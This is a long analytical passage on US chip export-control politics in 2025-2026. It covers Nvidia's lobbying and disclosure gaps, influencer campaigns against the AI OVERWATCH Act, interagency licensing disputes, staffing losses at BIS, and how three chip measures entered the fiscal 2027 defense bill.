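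The totals aren't strictly comparable either. SEMI calculates its spending under the lobbying law's definitions, while Nvidia uses the tax code's. The tax definition includes state lobbying and appeals to the general public. It leaves out most contacts with officials outside the White House who rank below deputy secretary, unless the contacts concern legislation. Nvidia's total therefore doesn't have to include the cost of lobbying the head of BIS, who ranks below deputy secretary, to approve a license.

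*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the government watchdog POGO, put combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies reported only $4.4 million. POGO may have added reports from outside lobbying firms, which can count the same money twice.

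CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort that cost nearly $10.5 million, some of it spent through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find where $3.7 million of that came from.

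### What the reports leave out

The most valuable lobbying on chips may be the kind that companies don't have to itemize. By law, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their working time over three months. A chief executive who meets the president a few times a year falls far below that.

In April 2025 Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The White House then dropped its plans to restrict the H20, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). But the administration imposed a license requirement on the chip the same month, so any effect the dinner had was brief. Huang has also sat on a White House advisory council on AI.

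Teter gave better evidence of access when he testified under oath to House investigators on December 2, 2026. He said that a senior Commerce official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and worked their changes into a proposal for the government. Lobbying reports would not disclose the customers' role in editing the terms.

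Payments for commentary are also hard to trace. The lobbying law doesn't require anyone to disclose paying a columnist or influencer to criticize a bill. A company that uses the tax definition would include the payment in its total but wouldn't have to identify it.

Companies can also give money to policy institutes, whose experts testify and write about the bills, without listing the gifts in their quarterly reports. They pay dues to trade associations as well. Shareholders have asked Nvidia to publish its payments for such indirect lobbying, noting in a resolution posted by ICCR, a coalition of investors, that Intel and Qualcomm already do so. Nvidia promises in its published policy to report on its political contributions twice a year. The company has also formed a political action committee, which must disclose its donations to candidates separately.

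Foreign companies get help from their governments. ASML has to report its American lobbyists, but the Dutch and South Korean embassies don't have to report their conversations with members of Congress. The December 2026 text protects Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, and there is no public record of who asked for that.

### Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act

When the Senate took up the GAIN AI Act in September 2025, both sides were already lobbying hard. Supporters urged Senate leaders to keep it in the defense bill, calling it a "measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution" to domestic chip shortages, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Nvidia answered that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. It argued that the bill would address a problem that did not exist and reduce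 competition worldwide.

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose during the fight, from a little over $1.7 million in the first half of 2025 to roughly twice that in the second half. Its fourth-quarter report, as summarized by Quiver Quantitative, lists $1.46 million and names the defense bill.

In early December, while negotiators were settling the text, Huang met privately with Trump and then with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to AllMind AI's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. The committee's chairman was one of the four people who had to consent to the measure. On December 3, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the act out of the text.

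The meetings, the spending and the White House's opposition are well documented. It is harder to show that Nvidia's lobbying caused Congress to drop the act, because none of the negotiators publicly explained the decision. The Business Times describes a Nvidia-led effort with White House backing. But the White House also had its own reason to oppose the act, which would have put American orders first and could have delayed the H200 sales that Trump announced a day after the final text came out. Nvidia may have achieved more by persuading Trump to allow those sales than by lobbying Congress against the act.

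The side with the larger lobbying budgets lost. Amazon and Microsoft together reported spending more than five times as much on lobbying as Nvidia in 2025, but they had many other issues to pursue, from taxes to antitrust, and Amazon didn't support the act openly. For Nvidia, access to China was one of the main reasons to lobby.

The win didn't end the push in Congress for tighter chip controls. While the GAIN AI Act was failing, lawmakers were considering a stricter bill that would make Commerce refuse exports of any chip more powerful than those it already allowed, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act two weeks later.

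### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

On January 15, 2026, six days before the committee vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act, conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X. It had received little public attention until then. About a dozen accounts, several with more than a million followers, attacked it within 27 hours. The accounts included those of the activist Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, who managed Trump's 2020 campaign for most of its length.

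Model Republic, a publication of the AI watchdog group The Midas Project, compared the posts. Seven accounts wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power, and three named Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, as the person who would gain it. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two posts had "AI" typed with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, a mistake people rarely make unless they are copying text.

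Some of the claims were false. One account wrote that the bill had a long list of Democratic sponsors, but all its sponsors at the time were Republicans. Loomer wrote that Jeffries could approve sales to China if Democrats won the House. The bill gave Congress no power to approve sales, only a chance to block them, and Jeffries couldn't have blocked them by himself.

The shared wording and the typo are good evidence that at least some of the authors worked from a common text, but they don't show that anyone paid. Political allies often share talking points for free, and Model Republic acknowledged that this could have happened here.

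Model Republic suspected payment because several of the accounts had taken part in promotions linked to Influenceable, a company that pays conservative influencers. The Texas Tribune (2023) had reported on people who attended an Influenceable event and later posted in defense of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, during his impeachment. Model Republic wrote that it did not know whether Influenceable had organized the January posts. In a follow-up about similar posts against a Florida data center bill, Johnston called the company's involvement likely (*Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*). Loomer has denied taking money for her posts. Influenceable and Nvidia did not respond to questions.

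Mast blamed Nvidia, writing on X that Huang and his "paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies, but he gave no evidence that Nvidia had paid anyone. Nvidia had a motive, but so did other opponents of the bill, including people who wanted to protect Trump's authority. As of December 2026, nobody had publicly shown who wrote the common text.

If the campaign was meant to stop the bill in committee, it failed, since only two members voted no. It may still have shown Republican leaders that a floor vote would anger part of Trump's base, but no leader has given that as a reason for not holding one.

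### Why blocking is easier than passing

Supporters of a chip bill have to win at every stage, from the committee chair to the president, so opponents can stop it by winning at any one. In the GAIN case, Nvidia needed only a few negotiators to leave a provision out and didn't have to persuade a majority of either chamber.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of them. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other side, and the best predictor of success was defending existing policy. The book cautions that this doesn't make money harmless, because existing policy already reflects the influence of those who were powerful in earlier fights.

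In *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), Amy McKay used interviews about 77 policy proposals to estimate that it took about 3.5 lobbyists supporting a proposal to offset one opposing it. The interviews date from the 1980s, and chip bills are an unusual subject, so the exact ratio may not apply to them.

Lobbying can be worth the cost even when it rarely changes the outcome. In a 2016 study of energy bills, Karam Kang found that spending had a very small effect on whether a provision became law, but that the average return was still above 130 percent because the stakes were high. If a chip bill would cost a company $10 billion in profit, $5 million of lobbying breaks even if it lowers the bill's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. Nvidia's lobbying is therefore weak evidence that it expected to win.

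Companies gain another advantage when the executive branch loosens export controls, because Congress then has to pass a law to restore them. Nvidia was seeking a policy change until December 2025, when Trump agreed to the H200 sales. After that, Nvidia was defending the status quo, and supporters of controls had to get a bill through Congress.

### How much lobbying explains

Nvidia reported spending $2.54 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 50 percent more than in the same period of 2025, the year it prevailed. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip measures in the new defense bill. Yet the negotiated text in December contained three of those measures.

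The Senate's defense bill included a major chip measure in both years, so the difference arose in the final negotiations. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle, predicted that the November spying allegations would help the bills. The Business Times says criticism of Huang and Nvidia persuaded lawmakers to back the package. Huang had a chance to make Nvidia's case to the Senate Banking Committee in private a year earlier, but this time he appeared at a public hearing about his conduct.

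This fits the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He found that companies usually get their way on technical subjects that voters ignore, because politicians defer to the companies' expertise, but lose much of this advantage once a subject becomes prominent. Few voters had heard of the GAIN AI Act, while many more had heard of Huang's resignation and return.

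The scandal can't be the whole explanation. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained that no committee had examined the GAIN AI Act, but opponents couldn't say that about these three bills, because House Foreign Affairs had approved them all by November. The bills also had different opponents, and Micron was reportedly working to pass one of them. Two years are too few to show whether the package would have survived without the allegations.

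Lobbying may also have affected what the measures contain. In the final talks, negotiators halved the notice period for licenses, let Commerce change the ban's threshold sooner and softened the MATCH Act. These changes help the companies, but they also suit an administration that wants to keep its discretion, and the public record doesn't show who secured them. Under the text, Nvidia can still apply for licenses to sell China the H200, the chip it had persuaded Trump to release a year earlier.

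## How disagreement inside the executive branch affects Congress

Officials from four departments review chip licenses, and in 2025 and 2026 several of Trump's senior advisers disagreed with him or with each other about what Nvidia should sell to China. Members of Congress used these disputes as evidence for their bills. But officials who opposed a sale didn't necessarily support those bills, because they could still want the president to have the final say.

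### How the departments settle a disputed license

In December 1995, *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) gave the departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review any application for a dual-use license. BIS has nine days to check an application and pass it on, and the other departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the law and the regulation that justify it. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

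If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which has officials from all four departments. The commerce secretary appoints its chair, who hears the others' recommendations and then decides alone. A department that loses can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, and then to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the department heads. Commerce chairs both bodies, which decide by majority vote, and the last appeal is to the president.

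Take the order for 10,000 H200s that Nvidia submits on February 1, 2027, and suppose Defense objects because the buyer has worked with a Chinese military university. These are the latest dates for each step:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 10 | BIS refers the application to the other departments |
| March 12 | Defense recommends denial, while State and Energy recommend approval |
| March 26 | The Operating Committee's chair approves the license |
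| March 31 | Defense appeals to the Advisory Committee |
| April 11 | The Advisory Committee votes |
| April 16 | The defense secretary appeals to the Review Board |
| April 27 | The Review Board votes |
| May 2 | The defense secretary appeals to the president |

The steps add up to 90 days, the order's limit for settling a case or sending it to the president. A case can take much longer, because the president has no deadline and the count pauses while the applicant answers questions or officials check the buyer.

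Defense would lose in the Advisory Committee by three votes to one. If State changed sides, the vote would be tied, and a tie leaves the chair's decision in place. Defense would therefore need both State and Energy to overturn an approval. But the defense secretary can take any case to the president, so Commerce has a reason to compromise first.

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, writes in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that only about 1 percent of license applications reached the committee, which decides disputes between departments. Departments appealed 5 to 10 percent of its decisions. At those rates, the 30,500 applications that BIS processed in 2025 would have produced about 300 disputes and 15 to 30 appeals.

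The process also depends on the departments trusting each other. In June 2025 GAO reported that Defense officials had identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had already agreed to. The officials found out by chance while looking up precedents for new applications. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven, saying the conditions were redundant or didn't apply to the transaction. Reviewers also told GAO that they sometimes recommended denial just to start a dispute, because BIS would then have to share more information about the buyer.

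ECRA contains only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with the 1995 order, so a president could change most of these steps with a new order.

### Voting on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. It must vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless all members agree to wait. Departments can appeal to the same panels that hear license disputes, and from there to the president.

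These rules make it easier to add companies than to remove them, but they don't help if the administration has decided not to change the list. BIS added 465 entries in 2023 and 142 in 2025. By July 2026 it had added none for nine months, the longest gap since 2008, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, cited by S&P Global (2026). Reuters reported in June that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek. The most likely reason is the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in October 2025. According to a Reuters report republished by Air Freight News, the truce led the Commerce Department to pause new restrictions on trade with China.

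### Why the departments disagree

Commerce's main job is to help American companies sell, but it also contains the bureau that blocks some of their sales. In license reviews, it tells the other departments when a refusal would make an American company lose business even though the buyer could get a substitute from a foreign competitor. Kim says its role is not to plead for industry at the expense of security. Defense considers whether the export would strengthen another country's military, Energy looks for uses in nuclear weapons, and State considers relations with the country concerned.

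Kim notes that the departments define national security differently when an export has no obvious military use, and that the political climate affects their definitions. AI chips usually have no obvious military use. If Nvidia wants to sell H200 chips to a Chinese buyer, Commerce might ask whether Huawei would fill the order instead, while Defense might ask whether the Chinese army could use the buyer's data center. State has to think about the Dutch and Japanese governments, which might wonder why they should restrict sales of their chipmaking machines to China while Nvidia sells chips there.

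The White House also has a trade deal to protect. A former official in the first Trump administration and the Biden administration told The Wire China in September 2025 that "export controls aren't in vogue" and that little would happen on them until Trump had most of what he wanted on trade (*Walling Off China*, 2025).

Later that month Kessler issued a rule that extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Within days China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, citing the rule as one reason. The administration suspended the rule for a year as part of the truce. Career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to carry out, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics. A person familiar with the bureau disputed that account.

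In the spring of 2026, as Trump prepared to visit Beijing, Politico reported that officials were under orders to avoid upsetting China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Stephen Miller, a deputy White House chief of staff, were enforcing the orders, according to the report, which the political scientist Daniel Drezner quotes.

### The disputes over the H20, Blackwell and H200

When the administration lifted its ban on H20 sales in July 2025, it said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 still lists the ban among the year's achievements.

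The clearest case of advisers changing Trump's mind came that October. Huang had urged him to allow sales of Blackwell chips, and Trump planned to raise the subject with Xi in South Korea. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials warned that the sales could threaten national security, according to The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also opposed the sales. Trump left the chips out of the October 30 meeting after facing what the Journal's report, as reprinted by Mint, called "nearly unified opposition from his top advisers".

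Trump then considered allowing sales of the less powerful H200 to China. On November 24 Lutnick said that the president was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, led the officials who favored selling advanced chips. They argued that the sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia and AMD, according to Alper's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. Trump announced the H200 sales on December 8, and by December 18 Commerce had sent the first license applications to the other departments.

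In early February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department had finished its analysis but the State Department was pressing for tougher conditions. Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew the terms, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*. By then the US government was willing to let ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the proposed customer-screening requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026).

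On February 10 Lutnick told a congressional hearing that Commerce had worked out the terms with State and that Nvidia "must live with" them. Asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on their use of the chips, he deferred to Trump (BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*, 2026). By mid-May the government had approved licenses for about ten Chinese companies (TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026).

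The administration also had trouble settling its policy for the rest of the world. In early 2026 Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have replaced Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. In July Warren complained that BIS still had not issued a replacement.

### Staff losses and slow licenses

BIS had trouble keeping up with its work while these disputes went on.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 37,943 | about 30,500 |
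| Average processing time | 38 days | 62 days |

The 2023 figures cover the fiscal year that ended that September. The bureau as a whole lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, between 2024 and April 2026, according to Transport Topics. At least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licenses left. The office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff.

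The licensing unit was stretched even before these departures. GAO found that the unit had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, although the number of applications BIS processed rose 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016.

Many in the industry blame Kessler for the delays. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he has insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every license, and that Lutnick often demands to make the final decision. Earlier heads of the bureau rarely looked at individual applications. A person familiar with BIS denied that tighter control had caused a backlog and pointed to a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 and a 15 percent drop in applications.

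Kessler can't be blamed for all of the delay, because the average processing time had already reached 60 days in 2024, before he took office in March 2025. But the average excludes applications that BIS is still processing. The Semiconductor Industry Association found that licenses for its members' exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days in the first half of 2025. CSIS surveyed technology exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. More than half of the respondents said they had lost business, and 76 percent of those that disclosed the value of their delayed exports put it above $10 million.

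The administration says its predecessor was lax and that it is being careful. In fiscal 2023, BIS denied only 2 percent of applications, according to a Reuters report on Marine Link. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses to sell to companies on the Entity List, compared with 16 new ones from April to December 2025. Some of the delay may come from closer scrutiny, which many in Congress want, but that would not explain long waits for exports to Canada.

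Congress can respond through the budget. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked a House committee in July to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. He asked for only 38 more positions in the licensing unit, for engineers and other experts who would support enforcement cases. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

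Because the bureau has lost experienced rule writers, it could miss the deadlines that the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act would set, even if its leaders want to meet them.

### How the disputes reach Congress

Agencies are supposed to give Congress the same position. The White House budget office reviews most testimony and official comments on bills before agencies send them. Members therefore learn about disagreements mainly by questioning officials, reading leaks and talking to former officials.

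Members of Congress can use hearings to find out how the executive branch made its decisions. At the July hearing, Kessler said BIS did not need formal approval from State, Defense or Energy to send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company it now needs a license. BIS used such letters to stop H20 sales in April 2025 and to restrict Anthropic's newest AI models in June 2026. Commerce can therefore tighten controls on a company by itself, but the other departments have a right to review any license it wants to grant. Meeks complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

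An official's answer can also prompt members of Congress to ask for more detail. At a Senate hearing in April, Lutnick said that no H200s had been sold to China, which he attributed to Beijing's wish to keep investment in its own industry, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Senator Chris Coons (2026), a Delaware Democrat, followed up in May by asking how many H200s Commerce had licensed and how many had been shipped.

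Republicans ask such questions too, but more gently. A week after Trump announced the H200 sales, Moolenaar requested a briefing on the decision. He wrote that the sales could undercut an advantage "that President Trump achieved in his first term" (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*).

Much of the detail comes from leaks. Bloomberg spoke to more than 20 anonymous people for its account of BIS. On July 29 Warren sent Lutnick and Kessler a letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asking why licenses were slow and whether the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly. Seven of the letter's 23 footnotes cite the same Politico article about Kessler. Officials who lose an argument can thus leak it to the press and get a senator to raise it again, though sources with a grievance may exaggerate. GAO's report,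 which Schumer requested, is more reliable because its auditors could compare the departments' accounts.

Agencies also help committees draft bills. Staff commonly send a draft to the agency that would carry it out, whose lawyers and engineers point out mistakes without endorsing the bill. Writing a threshold for AI chips requires this help. As experienced officials leave BIS, members may rely more on former officials such as Pottinger, Fedasiuk and McGuire, who know the subject and are free to disagree with the administration.

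### White House positions and veto threats

When a bill approaches a floor vote, the White House can publish a statement of administration policy, which may threaten a veto. Bush did so before vetoing the 1990 export bill. But members have reason to discount a veto threat when the president needs the bill. Clinton, for example, did not carry out his threats over the 1997 limits on computer exports.

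The White House opposed the chip bills less formally. It called House members to stop the GAIN AI Act in November 2025, and Sacks attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act on social media in January 2026. In September, when Senate Democrats pressed for votes on the bills, White House spokesman Kush Desai said the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". In the remarks Roll Call quoted, he neither endorsed the bills nor threatened a veto.

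### Bill clauses that give other departments a say

Members who distrust Commerce have often tried to strengthen the departments that disagree with it, as they did in the 1997 computer law and the House Armed Services Committee's bill of 2002.

ECRA made more modest changes. It required the president to review how the departments settle disputes and report to Congress within 180 days, according to the U.S. Code's *Review of interagency dispute resolution process*. It also required the Operating Committee to decide cases involving emerging and foundational technologies by majority vote, instead of leaving the decision to its chair. An amendment the House considered in 2021 failed; by Kim's account, it would have let any one department's view dominate the process.

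Kim argued that the amendment was based on a mistaken belief that officials routinely ignored Defense. She said that most of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations, and that the chair overruled Defense only when the facts or the regulations did not support a denial. She was defending her own record, and GAO's later findings suggest that Defense had some grounds for complaint. But she also made a good argument that a department that dislikes a policy should get the regulation changed instead of fighting over individual licenses.

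The main weakness of such clauses is that the secretaries of defense and state also work for the president. A veto for Defense helps Congress only if the secretary is willing to use it, which would have been doubtful in the spring of 2026, when officials were under orders not to provoke China.

Congress can also require more information about licensing. An August 2025 law makes BIS report every year on license applications involving companies on the Entity List, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). A bill, H.R. 8289, would require quarterly reports on processing times and on how many applications are on hold, with another agency, or awaiting a second signature, according to the tracking site Congress Docket. Members could then learn where applications were stuck without relying on leaks.

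### When division helps a bill

Disagreement inside the executive branch helps a bill most when members can side with part of the administration without opposing the president. The ban on Blackwell sales is the best example. Rubio, Greer and Lutnick had opposed the sales, and Trump had not allowed them. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee added the ban to the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, Republicans were voting for a policy the administration already followed. At the same meeting, they rejected a symbolic clause against H200 sales, which Trump had approved.

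The satellite law of 1998 followed a more open split, in which Clinton approved a Loral launch while his own Justice Department was investigating the company. Agreement among departments can also help loosen a law, as the joint Defense and State report on satellites did in 2012.

When the White House takes a single position against a bill, it can stop the bill even if officials disagree about the underlying sales. Weeks after advisers talked Trump out of the Blackwell sales, the White House was working against the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers first in every sale. An official can oppose one sale without supporting a law that covers all of them. The White House's opposition may not have been the only reason the act failed.

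These disputes probably don't matter much once the president has decided. Trump announced the H200 sales before the departments had finished reviewing a single application, and none of the departments stopped the sales. Lutnick opposed selling Blackwell chips in October and was defending the H200 terms by February. The freeze on the Entity List shows that the White House can also make a voting rule irrelevant.

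But officials still affected the terms and timing of the H200 sales. About five months passed between Trump's announcement and the reports of approved licenses, partly because the State Department wanted stricter conditions and Nvidia resisted them. During those months, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts. Deliveries were also delayed because Beijing was holding back its companies' purchases. Advisers had more influence over the proposal to sell Blackwell chips, because they objected before Trump had committed himself, and he dropped the idea.

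## How three chip measures entered the fiscal 2027 defense bill

By mid-July 2026, nearly four months before the allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts were all in the package of additions to the Senate's defense bill. The GAIN AI Act had got just as far in 2025, but negotiators dropped it. The allegations probably mattered most at the last stage, when a few committee leaders had to agree to keep the measures in.

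### The Senate package and the Iran war

Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the three bills in his manager's amendment. Senators led by Banks and Warren had pushed for this, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a July 15 news report that Banks posted on his site. The package already included one concession, a cut in the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. The administration had not yet stated a public position on any of the bills.

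Banks presented his bill as support for Trump. His press release, published by the Indiana radio station WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), said that the act would codify the president's own restrictions and that BIS's H200 rule had already adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. The claim about codifying Trump's restrictions was fair for the Blackwell ban, which matched existing policy. It described the rest of the bill less well, because Commerce would have had to make new certifications to Congress before licensing the H200s that Trump had decided to sell.

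Beijing objected within days. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the Senate's move a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry.

Senate Democrats then blocked the defense bill on July 14 over the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). They also objected to the bill's cost. The dispute was unrelated to chips, and the bill was about to include three chip measures that Democratic leaders wanted.

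The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that a vote for any defense measure meant "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight" (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House also arranged to attach the defense bill to the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, but Senate Republican leaders said they didn't have the votes to pass it.

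By September, members of Congress expected no progress on the defense bill until after the November elections. Xi's state visit to Washington gave Senate Democrats a reason to press for the chip measures anyway. Warren argued that Congress should set AI export policy by law rather than leave it to talks with China that included technology executives. Nvidia had said that the H200 licenses granted in May attracted little interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of the company's data-center revenue in the second quarter, Roll Call reported.

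Industry groups used the delay to lobby. On September 3, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. They argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology" would make foreign customers stop trusting American products. They also criticized the MATCH Act on diplomatic grounds.

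By early October, the leaders of the Armed Services committees were working on a single text. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that much else depended on the bill. The House version would extend a law, due to expire in December, on sharing information about cyberattacks. The Senate committee's version would briefly extend the Export-Import Bank, which helps finance American exports. Members with no interest in chips therefore had reasons to want a defense bill before the end of the year.

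### The allegations about Huang and Megaspeed

In early November, news organizations reported that Huang had had a romantic relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. American officials suspect the executive of spying for China. The Chinese government denies this, and Huang also disputes it, PBS News reported in December.

Separately, American prosecutors allege in a federal indictment that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *The Business Times*. *Newsweek* reported in December that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

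Huang stepped down as chief executive. On November 12 House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that there was "a developing consensus in Congress" about limiting chip exports to China and that he favored limits himself. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted a Senate aide who said Republicans were keen to put the restrictions in the defense bill. Johnson's support mattered because House leaders had brought only one of the chip bills to the floor.

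Members were pressing for four bills that week, including the Remote Access Security Act. According to Reuters, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China because they feared that Washington would restrict such rentals with a measure like this one.

Lawmakers also criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They complained that the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List, and they doubted that it was supervising Nvidia's exports properly. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out.

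The administration tightened some controls that month. BIS issued its rule on large-scale chip rental, although it had probably started writing the rule before the scandal. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Commerce also restricted seven Asian companies.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23 after Trump vouched for him. The next day, Senator Tom Cotton, who sponsored the Chip Security Act, demanded tighter controls. Talking Points Memo reported that Cotton wrote that the Megaspeed affair was "just the tip of the iceberg". He also wrote that he had warned the administration about smuggling and remote access from the start.

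### Tim Scott's consent and the December hearing

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on December 3. Its chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding the three bills to the defense bill shortly before he opened the hearing. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, according to Faisal. Huang's answers therefore can't have persuaded Scott, but the allegations, or the prospect of chairing a televised hearing about them, could have. The Business Times writes that support for stricter controls grew after the hearing, which may be true of members in general.

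Huang denied sharing sensitive information. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which strengthened the case for tracking chips. In his prepared testimony, he conceded that he had been slow to recognize Nvidia's geopolitical role, and he said national security came first. According to IANS, Banks later said this contradicted everything Huang had told senators in private.

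Huang had publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act earlier in the year. At the hearing, Banks spoke as if Huang now supported new controls and reminded him of Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. "Nvidia spent $5 million dollars", Banks said, to make him abandon that bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, Faisal reports. Neither Faisal nor IANS quotes Huang endorsing a particular bill, so it is unclear how far his position had changed. Banks's figure is also misleading, because it is roughly what Nvidia spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

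Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The Chip Security Act, one of the measures, would make the government require something similar, so Nvidia had less to gain from fighting that bill than it had in the spring.

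The ban on Blackwell sales would not cost Nvidia much in the short run either. The government was already refusing those sales, and Nvidia had stopped selling the H200s it was licensed to sell in China. It told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. In the longer run, Nvidia would lose the chance to change Trump's mind about Blackwell, as it had about the H200.

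### What changed between the versions

The negotiated text mostly gives the executive branch more discretion than the earlier bills did, but its rules on chip rental and export volumes are stricter than those in the spring versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

| Subject | Earlier version | December 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Blackwell-class sales | At least two years | At least 18 months |
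| Notice to Congress before other licenses | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 15 days |
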